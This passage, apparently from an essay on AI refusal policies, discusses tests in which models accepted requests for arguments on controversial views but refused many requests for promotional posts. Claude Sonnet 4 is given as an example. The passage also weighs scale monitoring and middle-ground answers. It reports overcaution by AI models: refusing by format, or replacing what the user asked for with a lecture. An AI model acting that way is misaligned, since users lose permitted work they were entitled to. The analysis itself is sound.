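Models may also misjudge how much the format of a text matters. In tests by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, six of the eight models were more willing to set out the arguments for a controversial view than to write a Facebook post promoting it. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted all the requests for arguments but only 58% of those for posts. This caution makes sense if the user intends to publish the post. But anyone can paste a list of arguments into Facebook, so a text's format is only a rough guide to how easily someone could misuse it.

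Scale is the hardest feature for a model to judge. A user can ask for one post in each of a hundred conversations, and no single request will look unusual. Only the company can detect the pattern by monitoring activity across an account. This monitoring intrudes on the privacy of everyone who uses the service to write fiction, and it does nothing about models that people run on their own computers.

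The ADL and The Future of Free Speech disagree about how much a model should refuse, but both see value in responses between a flat refusal and full compliance. The ADL wants models to redirect users from hateful material when a refusal isn't necessary. The Future of Free Speech praises answers that engage with a sensitive request while adding relevant information. In its tests, an answer with counterarguments still counted as accepting the request, but one that contradicted what the user had asked for counted as a refusal. By that standard, a model that gave the engineer his full speech and let his daughter answer it would have accepted the request, while one that turned the story into a lecture on why he was wrong would have refused it.
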